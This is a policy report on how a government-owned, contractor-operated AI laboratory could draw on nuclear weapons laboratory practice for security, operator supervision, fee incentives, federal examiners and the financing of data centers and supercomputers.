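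Keeping classified networks separate seems to have worked, though the evidence is mostly the Department's own account, and officials could be unaware of a theft. Unclassified systems can also hold information useful to spies. In an earlier attack, a hacker took the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people who worked for NNSA from an unclassified system in Albuquerque. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006) covers how the Department handled that theft, which its most senior officials did not fully know about until months later. A foreign intelligence service could use a similar list from an AI laboratory to decide whom to approach.

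Microsoft urged customers to move to the online version of SharePoint and planned to stop supporting the version they run on their own servers in July 2026. A laboratory cannot use an ordinary online service on a network with no internet connection, so it would need suppliers willing to keep maintaining software for isolated machines and a way to check every update before bringing it onto the network.

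### What auditors keep finding

The Department fixes some of its cybersecurity weaknesses each year and leaves others open. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), which covered 29 locations, found that the Department and NNSA had addressed some earlier problems in their unclassified systems. The sites had closed 19 of the 63 recommendations made in 2024, leaving 44 open, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025).

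The next round produced 33 findings, 13 of them repeats from the year before, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026). These totals cover the whole Department, with no separate figures for the weapons laboratories, and count trivial and dangerous faults equally. The repeats are more worrying than the total because those sites had already been told what was wrong.

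In May 2026 the DOE Office of Inspector General finished a broader audit, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), but released only highlights because the full report contains sensitive information. Withholding the rest is reasonable, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the Department has improved.

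In a 2022 report on the weapons program, GAO found that NNSA had fully adopted only four of six basic cybersecurity practices in its ordinary computing, which includes the computers used to design weapons, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. Neither NNSA nor its contractors had fully adopted a strategy for continuously monitoring their systems. Three of seven site contractors did not think their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity, a serious gap for any laboratory that depends on outside suppliers. Some of these gaps may have closed since the report.

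The Department would also have to learn how to supervise AI. In December 2025 its inspector general warned that it had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported.

### What a guarded site would do for AI

A weapons laboratory could give an AI program guards, secure buildings, secret networks and people who know how to run them. These would make it much harder to walk in and steal a drive, or to attack unreleased weights over the internet. They would help less against the most determined state hackers, who are at the top of RAND's scale of attackers and might tamper with equipment before it arrived.

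The AI program would also bring new risks to its host. Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, notes in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that AI training and data preparation often take place on more open systems than weapons work does. Each company or cloud service that joins a project gives hackers another way in. A Chinese group known as Silk Typhoon has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

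Wentz also warns that if hackers targeted a company's AI at a weapons laboratory, the government might think they were scouting nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly than it otherwise would. He notes that this could deter some attackers. Even so, the risk of such a mistake is a good reason to give an AI laboratory its own site, or at least its own networks.

The government would probably also have to fence a new data center, wherever it could find the electricity, because of the size of future training runs. El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, draws about 30 megawatts. The 5-gigawatt training run that Belfield thinks possible by 2030 would need more than 160 times as much, and no weapons laboratory has a fenced building ready for a machine that large.

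Such a data center would also have far more visitors than a plutonium vault. If it had 100,000 AI chips and 5 percent of them failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 chips a day, in addition to working on the cables, pumps and power equipment. The chips and many of the spare parts would come from abroad. If the laboratory relied on the manufacturers' technicians, it would have to clear or escort them, and either would slow repairs during a training run, when each idle day would be very expensive.

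Y-12 had security lapses even with much less traffic. In 2005 the inspector general reported that 16 foreign construction workers had entered the site several times with false documents. In 2008 he reported that an employee of nearby Oak Ridge National Laboratory had taken an unclassified laptop into a limited area at Y-12, that staff had taken six days to report it, and that as many as 37 other laptops might have entered improperly.

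The nested areas could still work if the designers kept most of this traffic away from the chips. Power and cooling equipment could stand in an outer area, where uncleared contractors could service it. The chips and storage drives would go in an inner area, with a small cleared repair team and a large stock of spares. The laboratory should inspect the spares when they arrive. Drives that had held weights should never go back to the manufacturer, even under warranty, so the laboratory would have to destroy them on site.

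## Supervising the operator

Somebody has to keep checking that a laboratory's locked ports are still locked. At a weapons laboratory, the operator does most of that checking because NNSA's field offices are small. Federal officials judge how well the operator checks, decide part of its fee and can fine it.

### Officials on site

A field office has a manager, contracting officers, and specialists in safety and security. Some of its staff, called facility representatives, spend their days in the laboratory's nuclear facilities, watching the work and talking to the people who do it. Other federal managers, mostly in Washington, run the weapons programs and decide what the laboratory should deliver. A program manager who phones a physicist with a new demand cannot make the operator meet it without going through the contracting officer. At least on paper, this protects the laboratory from contradictory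 orders.

The operator audits its own safety, security and spending, records the faults it finds, tracks the repairs and shares the records with the field office. This is called its contractor assurance system. Federal officials then test whether the system works, instead of inspecting everything themselves. The weakness is that the operator reports its own faults to the people who set its fee. According to the Department's inspector general, federal officials at Y-12 understood their job under this system as "eyes on, hands off" before the 2012 break-in there. In 2015, GAO found that NNSA still had no complete guidance on how officials should use what operators told them.

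Several groups of inspectors work outside this relationship. The Department's Office of Enterprise Assessments has long inspected the laboratories' security, cybersecurity and safety, and does not run any of them itself. The inspector general and GAO also audit the laboratories. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a separate agency, keeps resident inspectors at Los Alamos and several other sites, and can recommend changes but not order them.

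An AI laboratory could have all of these except the last, which deals only with nuclear hazards. It would need the resident inspectors most, because a team that visits twice a year could miss a model's entire training.

### How a score becomes a fee

NNSA writes a performance plan for each laboratory every year. The plan sets and weights goals for weapons work, other national security work, science, operations and leadership. Officials collect evidence during the year, and the operator submits its own assessment. NNSA then scores each goal and combines the scores. The operator can argue its case, but the government alone decides the result.

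Federal purchasing rules tie each rating to a share of the performance fee. The dollar amounts below assume a maximum performance fee of $30 million a year, roughly what Triad can earn at Los Alamos.

| Rating | Share of the performance fee | Amount out of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91% to 100% | $27.3 million to $30 million |
| Very good | 76% to 90% | $22.8 million to $27 million |
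| Good | 51% to 75% | $15.3 million to $22.5 million |
| Satisfactory | Up to 50% | Up to $15 million |
| Unsatisfactory | None | Nothing |

In the year from November 2023, Triad received all but $2.5 million of a possible $49.7 million. More than half of that total depended on performance, so NNSA must have awarded Triad about 90 percent or more of the performance part. In its first year, Triad received only 66 percent of the performance part, or $15.1 million of $22.8 million. At that rate, it would have lost at least $8.4 million in the later year instead of $2.5 million.

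These sums are small compared with the laboratory's budget. The scores probably matter more when NNSA decides whether to extend the contract, because an extension brings another full year of fee.

Averaging can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the sponsor of an AI laboratory weighted research at 50 percent, security at 30 percent and operations at 20 percent. An operator that scored 95 for research, 60 for security and 90 for operations would average 83.5, a rating of "very good". It would receive $25 million of a possible $30 million, having lost $3.6 million for its poor security.

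The Department can address this through a standard clause on conditional payment of fee. For the worst safety and security failures, the government can take 26 to 100 percent of the fee the operator earned that year, including the fixed part. It can take 11 to 25 percent for less serious failures and up to 10 percent for the mildest. An AI contract should put the theft of unreleased weights and the hiding of a failed safety test in the worst group. The second matters because an operator whose fee depends on progress has a reason to keep bad results quiet.

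A yearly plan for an AI laboratory would also go out of date quickly. Even small changes to a warhead typically take a decade, so goals set in October still make sense the following September. An AI laboratory might abandon its main research direction by January, so its sponsor should be ready to rewrite the goals every quarter.

### Fines for security violations

In 1999 Congress gave the Department the power to fine its contractors for breaking the rules on classified information. The original limit was $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it. Investigators can count many violations in one case, so the Department was able to propose $3.3 million in penalties after the 2006 drug raid. The operator cannot bill the government for a fine under the contract. For certain nonprofit operators, though, the law limits a year's fines to that year's fee.

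The fines apply only to organizations that work under agreements with the Department of Energy. If the Commerce or Defense Department sponsored a cleared AI laboratory, that department would have to rely on cuts to the operator's fee or ask Congress for the power to impose similar fines.

### The report that led to NNSA

Congress created that power in the same law that created NNSA. In March 1999, amid heavy newspaper coverage of the Wen Ho Lee affair, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the weapons laboratories. The board, chaired by former senator Warren Rudman, issued its report, *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*, in June.

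Rudman's panel admired the laboratories' science but called the Department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself". Earlier reviews had contained similar warnings, and the Department had announced reforms that its staff then ignored or outlasted. The panel thought nobody could fix security while responsibility for it was spread across so many offices. It recommended moving the weapons work into a new agency, either largely separate within the Department or independent of it.

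Congress placed the new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), within the Department of Energy. The law, which Clinton signed in October 1999, gave NNSA its own administrator. To stop other parts of the Department from interfering, it required NNSA's staff to take orders only from their own managers, the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. Clinton disliked this separation and at first told the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, to do the administrator's job himself. The dispute was still unsettled when NNSA opened in March 2000.

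### What later reviews found

By 2012 Congress was unhappy enough with NNSA to ask for another review. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, led the review. Its report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), concluded that the reform, as the government had carried it out, had failed.

NNSA had never become as separate from the Department as Congress intended. It built up its own headquarters staff while the Department's staff kept control of safety, security and other rules, so a laboratory could receive instructions from both. Few officials had clear authority to make a decision, though many could delay one. The panel also described a breakdown of trust between the government and its operators. Officials had come to check individual transactions, and satisfying them took time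 and money that the laboratories could have spent on the mission.

The panel wanted to end the separation, put NNSA back under the Secretary's direct control, and make it clear who decided what. It also wanted to replace performance fees with fixed ones and reward good operators with longer contracts. It thought that negotiating over a few million dollars in fees each year encouraged both sides to concentrate on the score. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic above, but NNSA still uses performance fees, and Congress has kept the agency separate.

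In 2015 a second commission, led by Jared Cohon and TJ Glauthier, reviewed all seventeen of the Department's laboratories and found the same loss of trust. Officials had steadily taken over decisions about how to do the work, which were supposed to belong to the operator. The commission counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades. It recommended more authority for the field offices and fewer approvals for laboratories that had shown they could manage themselves. A joint panel of the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration followed NNSA's progress until 2020. It found that relations had improved but burdensome practices remained.

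These reviews partly agree with Rudman's. He found that nobody was clearly responsible for security, and the later panels found the same problem in most other areas. The Department had responded to each scandal by adding rules and people to check them, which is much easier than deciding who is in charge. The Y-12 break-in shows the danger of the opposite mistake, since it happened while NNSA was trying to interfere less with its operators.

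### Fifty-eight directives

The Department's latest attempt to reduce the rules is the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative, originally called Project Velocity. According to Berkeley Lab (2026), the initiative's first phase revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of them in that laboratory's contract. These directives include the August orders on security and on contractors' staff.

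The Department announced the changes in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) and said it was acting on more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others. It promised to preserve strong oversight and the protections for workers, the public and nuclear security. The laboratory leaders and specialists who helped choose the changes were among those who follow the rules, and they had an interest in having fewer of them.

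The total of 58 combines cancellations with revisions, and a revision can remove anything from one form to half a rulebook, so the total does not measure how much will change. The announcement cites no independent assessment, and ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) gives the same figures without an outside opinion. An assessment would be early, since in August Berkeley Lab still had weeks or months of work ahead to bring its own policies into line. A fair test would measure how much staff time the changes saved and whether accidents and security lapses rose over the following few years.

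### AI inside the weapons laboratories

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos (2025), had criticized the rules nine months earlier. It argues that structural, cultural and policy barriers keep the laboratories tied to old ways of working. It also says the country has little ability to use the most powerful AI models for many important defense needs, mainly because it lacks the computers and its policy and procurement are slow.

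They want the laboratories to set up a dedicated AI organization, insulated from these pressures but closely tied to the mission. It would try out new ways of working and spread them to everyone else. They also propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing power to run many AI agents on weapons problems and see what an enemy might discover by doing the same.

Generous and colleagues do not measure the delays, and they would benefit if the government took their advice. The Los Alamos AI office also helped pay for the work. But they know the laboratory, and employees rarely say in print that their own institution is too slow. If Los Alamos needs an organization protected from the laboratory's procedures just to use AI, a laboratory that builds AI could hardly work under the same procedures. Its sponsor should start with a short list of rules and require anyone who wants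 to add one to explain what it would prevent.

However, shielding the AI organization from government procedure can easily leave it unsupervised. It would still need someone outside it who could understand what it was doing.

### Who in government understands the work

The government has such people for nuclear weapons, including federal managers who have worked in weapons programs for decades. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's designs, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. An official who doubts one laboratory's answer can ask another, whose staff have the necessary clearances and are motivated to find mistakes.

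Nothing comparable exists for AI. The obvious candidate for supervising an AI laboratory is the Commerce Department's testing center, which the Federation of American Scientists chose to oversee its proposed laboratory. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That budget would pay five of the invented developer's 300 best-paid people. NNSA's three field offices cost nearly six times as much, and they supervise laboratories whose work the government already understands.

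CAISSI has also struggled to keep its staff. A new director lasted days in April, and his successor lasted a few months. In November the center had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The Associated Press reported other departures but did not say how many positions were vacant. The center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

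Two former officials told the news agency that the government had recently asked CAISSI's managers to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that its findings will be altered or buried for political reasons, and both could happen. A supervisor of a secret laboratory would need more protection from political pressure than CAISSI has, because outsiders could not check its work. In September the White House was still keeping its framework for voluntary model tests secret, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

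Supervising AI well also requires looking closely at how a system reaches its result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An examiner has to check every step to find serious mistakes the agent made along the way. A performance plan that counted only finished models and benchmark scores would also miss these mistakes.

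### Resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, proposes basing federal examiners at each leading AI developer. Government agencies and the national laboratories would agree on hazard levels for AI models within six months, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The examiners would then check the safeguards while the company was still building its models. They would have full access to facilities and models, but no say in business decisions or content moderation. The proposal is based on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

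The document reads like a politician's platform, with appeals to courage and to the safety of Americans, but it doesn't identify its author or issuing organization. This makes it hard to judge how much support the plan has. The document also omits the budget, the number of examiners, and where the government would find them.

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a separate blueprint, illustrated with a fictional company. In *The Frontier Scenario*, ten to twelve examiners work permanently at the company, where they can read its internal test results and trace who raised a concern with whom. A different team, from a national laboratory with special hiring and pay powers, has 30 days to test each finished model, before the company has added safeguards, on equipment the government controls.

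The story's most useful idea is a check on the company's honesty. Each quarter the company reports how much of its research is now done by AI systems, and the examiners write down their own estimate. If the two differ widely, the regulator knows that something is wrong. The same method would work well for a contractor assurance system, because it tests whether the operator's reports are true without inspecting everything.

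The fictional company is the twelfth that the law covers. Giving each company a team of twelve would take 144 examiners, and CAISSI's whole budget would provide about $69,000 for each examiner, even if it spent nothing on computers. A single cleared AI laboratory would be much easier to supervise. Twelve examiners for the fictional company's 1,500 cleared posts would be one for every 125 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.8 million a year. Hiring them through another national laboratory would avoid civil-service pay limits, but they might then be judging a laboratory that competes with their own for the Department's money.

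Private arrangements show why examiners need a right to go where they like. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the program OpenAI announced in November admits assessors from four organizations on much narrower terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list.

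OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. A government that owned the laboratory could write into the contract from the start that federal examiners may speak to any employee alone, read any message and inspect any training run, without telling the operator first.

### One laboratory, four possible supervisors

Congress has not settled who should supervise AI. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put mandatory testing inside the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A House bill of November 2026 would give the job to the National Security Agency and have the Commerce Department write the rules. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the House bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer,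 thinks private testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace the government. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send auditors into companies, as Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

A fourth bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down. Its penalties are by far the largest, at up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, enough to exceed Triad's maximum yearly fee in less than three days. But it covers only systems that the operator offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A government laboratory that sold nothing would therefore be exempt, even if its models were very dangerous.

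If several of these bills passed, a cleared AI laboratory could start with the same kind of overlapping authorities that Augustine and Mies found at NNSA. If none passed, its supervisors would have only the powers in the contract. The sponsor would also be judging a project it had asked Congress to fund. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict, since the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

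The law that sets up an AI laboratory should therefore name one sponsoring agency to direct it and run the field office. A separate body should have the power to test the models and stop a training run, and should report to Congress as well as the president. CAISI could become that body, but only with a budget several times larger, a director whom the White House could not dismiss within days, and staff with clearances. Hiring and clearing the staff would take at least a year, so the government would have to start well before the laboratory trained its first model.

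## Paying for buildings and computers

The laboratory would also need a building and computers before it could produce its first model. In a GOCO laboratory the government owns both, so Congress has to pay for them. The Department of Energy puts every large purchase through a series of approvals that can take years.

### Five approvals

The Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), an order approved on August 5, sets the current rules for construction and major equipment costing more than $50 million. A project normally needs five approvals, which the Department calls critical decisions 0 to 4.

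Suppose the invented developer's 1,500 cleared staff need a data center that draws 100 megawatts. The investment firm Brookfield plans a private 1.8-gigawatt campus at the Department of Energy's former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The project will cost more than $100 billion, including its power supply, according to the Department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost about $5.6 billion, slightly more than Los Alamos spends in a year. This estimate is crude because the Department did not say how much of the Paducah total would be spent on chips.

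At critical decision 0, the sponsor shows that it has a need it can meet only by building or buying something, and it has to describe that need without choosing a solution. For example, it could state a need for enough computing to train secret models, but it could not specify a data center at Los Alamos. A rough cost range then determines which official approves the later steps.

At critical decision 1, officials choose among alternatives such as a new building, a converted one or rented space. The contractor that would manage the construction is not allowed to compare the alternatives. Security specialists make a preliminary risk assessment if the project needs one. If the top of the cost range later grows by more than 50 percent, officials have to reconsider their choice.

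At critical decision 2, the Department fixes the cost, completion date and minimum performance by which it will judge the project. By then the environmental review is normally complete, and the design of a non-nuclear building must be mature enough to give 70 to 90 percent confidence in the plan. Critical decision 3 allows construction to start, and critical decision 4 allows the laboratory to start using the building once officials have checked that it does what they approved.

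Normally the Department cannot ask Congress for construction money before critical decision 2. It can get permission to ask sooner, but must then reach that decision within two years and cannot spend most of the money until officials approve the start of construction. If Congress passes a stopgap budget in the meantime, that will probably delay the project further, because agencies generally cannot start new projects under one.

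| Estimated cost | Who approves | Main independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Over $50 million, under $300 million | Head of the program office, who can delegate to the operator | Review of the cost and schedule by the program's own project office; separate cost estimate from $100 million |
| $300 million to under $1 billion | Under Secretary | Review of the cost and schedule by the Department's central project office; risk committee; yearly peer reviews |
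| $1 billion or more | Deputy Secretary | All of the above checks by the central office, plus outside reviews at the start and before construction |

The invented developer's data center would need the Deputy Secretary's approval at every step. Once the cost was fixed, any increase of more than $250 million would also need his approval. That is less than 5 percent of $5.6 billion, and an AI laboratory could easily exceed it by deciding mid-project that it needed more chips.

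Under the order, officials can speed up a project by approving equipment with long delivery times, such as transformers and chips, before the rest of the project. They can also combine steps. At the Savannah River Site, NNSA approved the cost and the start of construction together for a center that will train plutonium workers. A data center is a much more ordinary building, so its sponsor should ask for the same treatment. The sponsor should also specify the amount of computing it needs rather than a particular chip, because a better chip might replace that one before the building opens.

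### Fewer reviews

In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Department to delegate more decisions on projects of up to $300 million, and to limit independent reviews of those between $300 million and $1 billion. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) counted 80 current projects at the Department's contractor-run laboratories and weapons sites in January 2026, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion. Wright's changes could affect 66 of them.

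The Department's Office of Science, which sponsors most of the unclassified laboratories, had already delegated approval of 20 projects to the directors of nine laboratories. The directors work for the operators, so the organization that wants the building now also approves it. Officials expect the delegation to save time and money. GAO warned that with fewer reviews, cost estimates could become less reliable and officials could discover problems later. It cited a 2026 review that helped NNSA plan for rising costs on a project in New Mexico.

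Nobody yet knows who is right, because the changes are too recent and the Department had set no measure of success for them. Officials told GAO in March 2026 that the new order was on hold, but the Deputy Secretary signed it less than three weeks after the July report. The order makes delegation to operators a standing option, keeps outside reviews of the cost and schedule for projects of $300 million or more, and warns against relying on a project owner's estimate alone.

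The older rules did not keep NNSA's projects on budget. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), cost overruns on the agency's major projects grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and the projects' combined delays grew from 9 years to 30. Many of those buildings will handle plutonium or uranium, so a data center should be easier to finish on time and on budget, but a sponsor would still be taking a risk by promising Congress a firm opening date.

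Wright told Fox News that laboratory directors had collectively said an ordinary building could cost them 60 percent more than it would cost a business across the street. He blamed extra safety rules and paperwork, which discourage good construction firms from bidding. As Secretary, Wright wanted to cut those rules, and he offered no comparable buildings to support the directors' claim. If it is true, a data hall that cost a company $1 billion could cost a laboratory $1.6 billion. The chips inside should cost both about the same, so the percentage premium on the whole project would be much smaller.

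A laboratory can avoid most of these steps by building small. The Columbian reported in 2024 that Congress had raised the limit for NNSA minor projects from $5 million in 2003 to $30 million, and that the agency was planning 437 such projects at a total cost of about $5 billion. The average of about $11 million per project would pay for offices and a test room but not for a place to train frontier models.

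### The laboratories' supercomputers

Livermore's El Capitan is the largest computer at the weapons laboratories. It cost about $600 million and uses more than 44,000 AMD chips. The government announced it in August 2019, before choosing the chips, and it topped the world supercomputer ranking in November 2024. Classified work began in 2025, more than five years after the announcement.

Venado, at Los Alamos, is much smaller, with about 2,500 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with one suited to AI. Los Alamos announced the plan for the machine in 2021, and the computer company HPE installed it in early 2024. It now runs OpenAI's models for the weapons laboratories.

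NNSA (2025) announced two successor machines, Mission and Vision, in October 2025. HPE will build both with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Mission will do only classified work, according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25*, and will replace a machine called Crossroads. Vision will do unclassified science. Both are part of a $370 million Department investment, according to HPE (2025).

| Machine | Main chips | Cost | Power | Announced | In use |
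|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | AMD MI300A | About $600 million | About 30 megawatts | 2019 | Late 2024 |
| Venado, Los Alamos | NVIDIA Grace Hopper | Not announced | About 1.7 megawatts | 2021 | 2024 |
| Mission, Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Part of $370 million | Not announced | October 2025 | 2027 |
| Vision, Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Part of $370 million | Not announced | October 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |

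NVIDIA gave 2027 as the date for both Mission and Vision, but Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reported that NNSA expects Vision in 2028. Two or three years is a long time in AI, but Los Alamos lost less by waiting because it ordered chips that NVIDIA had not yet released. In *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory says each new AI chip should have more than 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado. That is a design target, and the laboratory will know the real figure only when it runs its own programs on the machine.

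Starlight, the first part of the Mission machine, was due at Los Alamos in late 2026 with two racks of 72 AI chips each. The laboratory is also getting a third machine, Veritas, for projects that its director pays for from the discretionary research fund. An AI laboratory should also have a machine for projects funded this way.

Los Alamos plans to build one or more small nuclear reactors and a 100,000-square-foot building for AI supercomputers, according to High Country News' *Nukes and AI Deepen New Mexico’s Water Crisis*. The laboratory's whole expansion, which includes making plutonium parts for warheads, could almost double its water use. The water level in the town's wells is already falling by one or two feet a year.

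### How much more companies spend

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, listed Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and has more than 30 times the power of El Capitan. The gap in computing capacity is even wider, because newer chips do more with each watt. At the Paducah rate, a government copy of Colossus 2 would cost about $53 billion.

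Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend the price of El Capitan about every seven hours, though not all of the spending is for AI. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans since the Tom's Hardware count.

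NNSA's budget for fiscal 2026 was roughly $25 billion, most of it for Weapons Activities and the rest for naval reactors, nonproliferation and federal staff. The four companies' planned spending on buildings and equipment was therefore about 29 times NNSA's whole budget. Congress could afford a 100-megawatt laboratory, but matching the companies would take far more money than the weapons laboratories have ever received.

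### Private data centers on federal land

The Department of Energy can provide land for data centers that companies pay to build. In April 2025 it listed 16 sites where companies might build AI data centers, including Los Alamos and Sandia, as The Independent's *U.S. energy department invites AI data center development at Los Alamos* reported. It then chose Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as the first four.

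In September 2025, NNSA asked for companies to finance, build, own and operate a data center on leased land at Savannah River, and to remove it when the lease ends. The following July, NNSA (2026) chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, using gas at first and nuclear power later. The lease has not been signed, and Amentum still needs permits and a security evaluation. Amentum is also one of the companies behind Livermore's operator, so NNSA is negotiating rent with a company that helps run one of its laboratories.

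The Paducah project is larger. Brookfield will develop and operate the campus, and the power company NextEra will build and own the power plants. The Department of Energy expects them to finish in 2031, but Kentucky's regulators still have to approve the power agreement. The Department announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March. Both sites are old uranium plants that workers are still decontaminating. The cleanup at Paducah will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), so demolition will continue near the data center for decades.

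RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 31 possible sites and found that almost none has enough generation for a gigawatt data center. This shortage explains why the Savannah River and Paducah plans both include power plants. New energy equipment would cost about as much as building the data center itself.

Federal ownership does not prevent local opposition either. Residents of Boulder City, Nevada, defeated a data center in 2026, and its developers moved the project to adjacent federal land. The Bureau of Land Management approved it, but a judge halted construction because the government had relied on an old environmental review for a solar farm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026). A cleared laboratory would also need a new review, and it would have to justify the project to its neighbors while revealing little about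 its work.

In all these projects the government owns little more than the land. The company owns the building and the computers, hires the technicians and chooses the customers. As landlord, the government has only the rights in the lease, whereas at a national laboratory its contracting officer can order the operator to stop work. RAND recommends formal guidelines on who is responsible for security in such partnerships. NNSA should settle those responsibilities before it signs a lease at Savannah River, because the company will have little reason to accept new restrictions afterward.

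### Renting the computers

A laboratory could also lease a building or rent computing from a cloud company. Under the August order, a project that uses private financing needs only critical decisions 0 and 1, after which the order no longer applies. This could save a year or more of reviews, but would remove the checks on whether the government was getting a reasonable price.

White House budget rules limit the savings. An agency can generally pay for a lease year by year only if the lease lasts no more than 75 percent of the equipment's useful life and the payments are worth no more than 90 percent of the equipment's value. If AI chips are useful for five years, the longest such lease is three years and nine months. The equipment must also be general-purpose, not built to the government's own special design, and a data hall built for secret work might fail that test. If a lease doesn't meet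 these conditions, the agency needs most of the money at the start, as it would for a purchase.

A laboratory in rented premises is contractor-operated but not fully government-owned. If the lease covers a whole building, the laboratory can still control the guards and doors. The government should sign the lease itself or make sure the lease can be transferred to a new operator, because replacing the operator could otherwise mean losing the computers.

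Cloud computing gives up more control, because the provider's staff run the machines and could copy what is on them. Amazon and Microsoft already use cleared employees to run separate data centers for secret government work, so the risk is manageable for many purposes. The cloud would still be a poor place to store the weights of an unreleased frontier model, particularly if the provider trained rival models.

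### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI in one platform for research. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. NNSA presents the Mission and Vision supercomputers as examples of the partnerships it needs. Bennet reports that NVIDIA and Oracle are building two more, Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne, an unclassified laboratory near Chicago.

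In some of these partnerships, companies pay for the computers instead of the government. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD for two computers at Oak Ridge. The companies would supply the machines and the capital, the Department would host them, and both sides would use them. The laboratory gets the computers sooner than if it had waited for Congress to fund them, but it has to share them with companies that have their own staff, software and customers.

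The rest of the mission is still mostly planning and agreements, and none of it is a government program for training frontier models. Early in 2026 Oak Ridge set up an institute to study data center design, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked companies how to build an AI data center, according to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*. Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, reported that in August the Department's Office of Science agreed to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology on quantum science, biotechnology and materials, and that the two were still discussing what else to include.

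| Way to get computing | What the government owns | Security control it gives up | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory machine paid for by Congress | Land, building and machine | None, apart from reliance on suppliers | Mission and Vision due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Private data center on federal land | Land only | Choice of staff, customers and equipment, unless the lease restricts them | Lease talks at Savannah River; Paducah due in 2031 |
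| Leased building | Whatever it installs inside | The owner's access, and the site when the lease ends | Allowed after two approvals |
| Rented cloud computing | None of the hardware | Administration and repair of the machines | Already in use for secret work |
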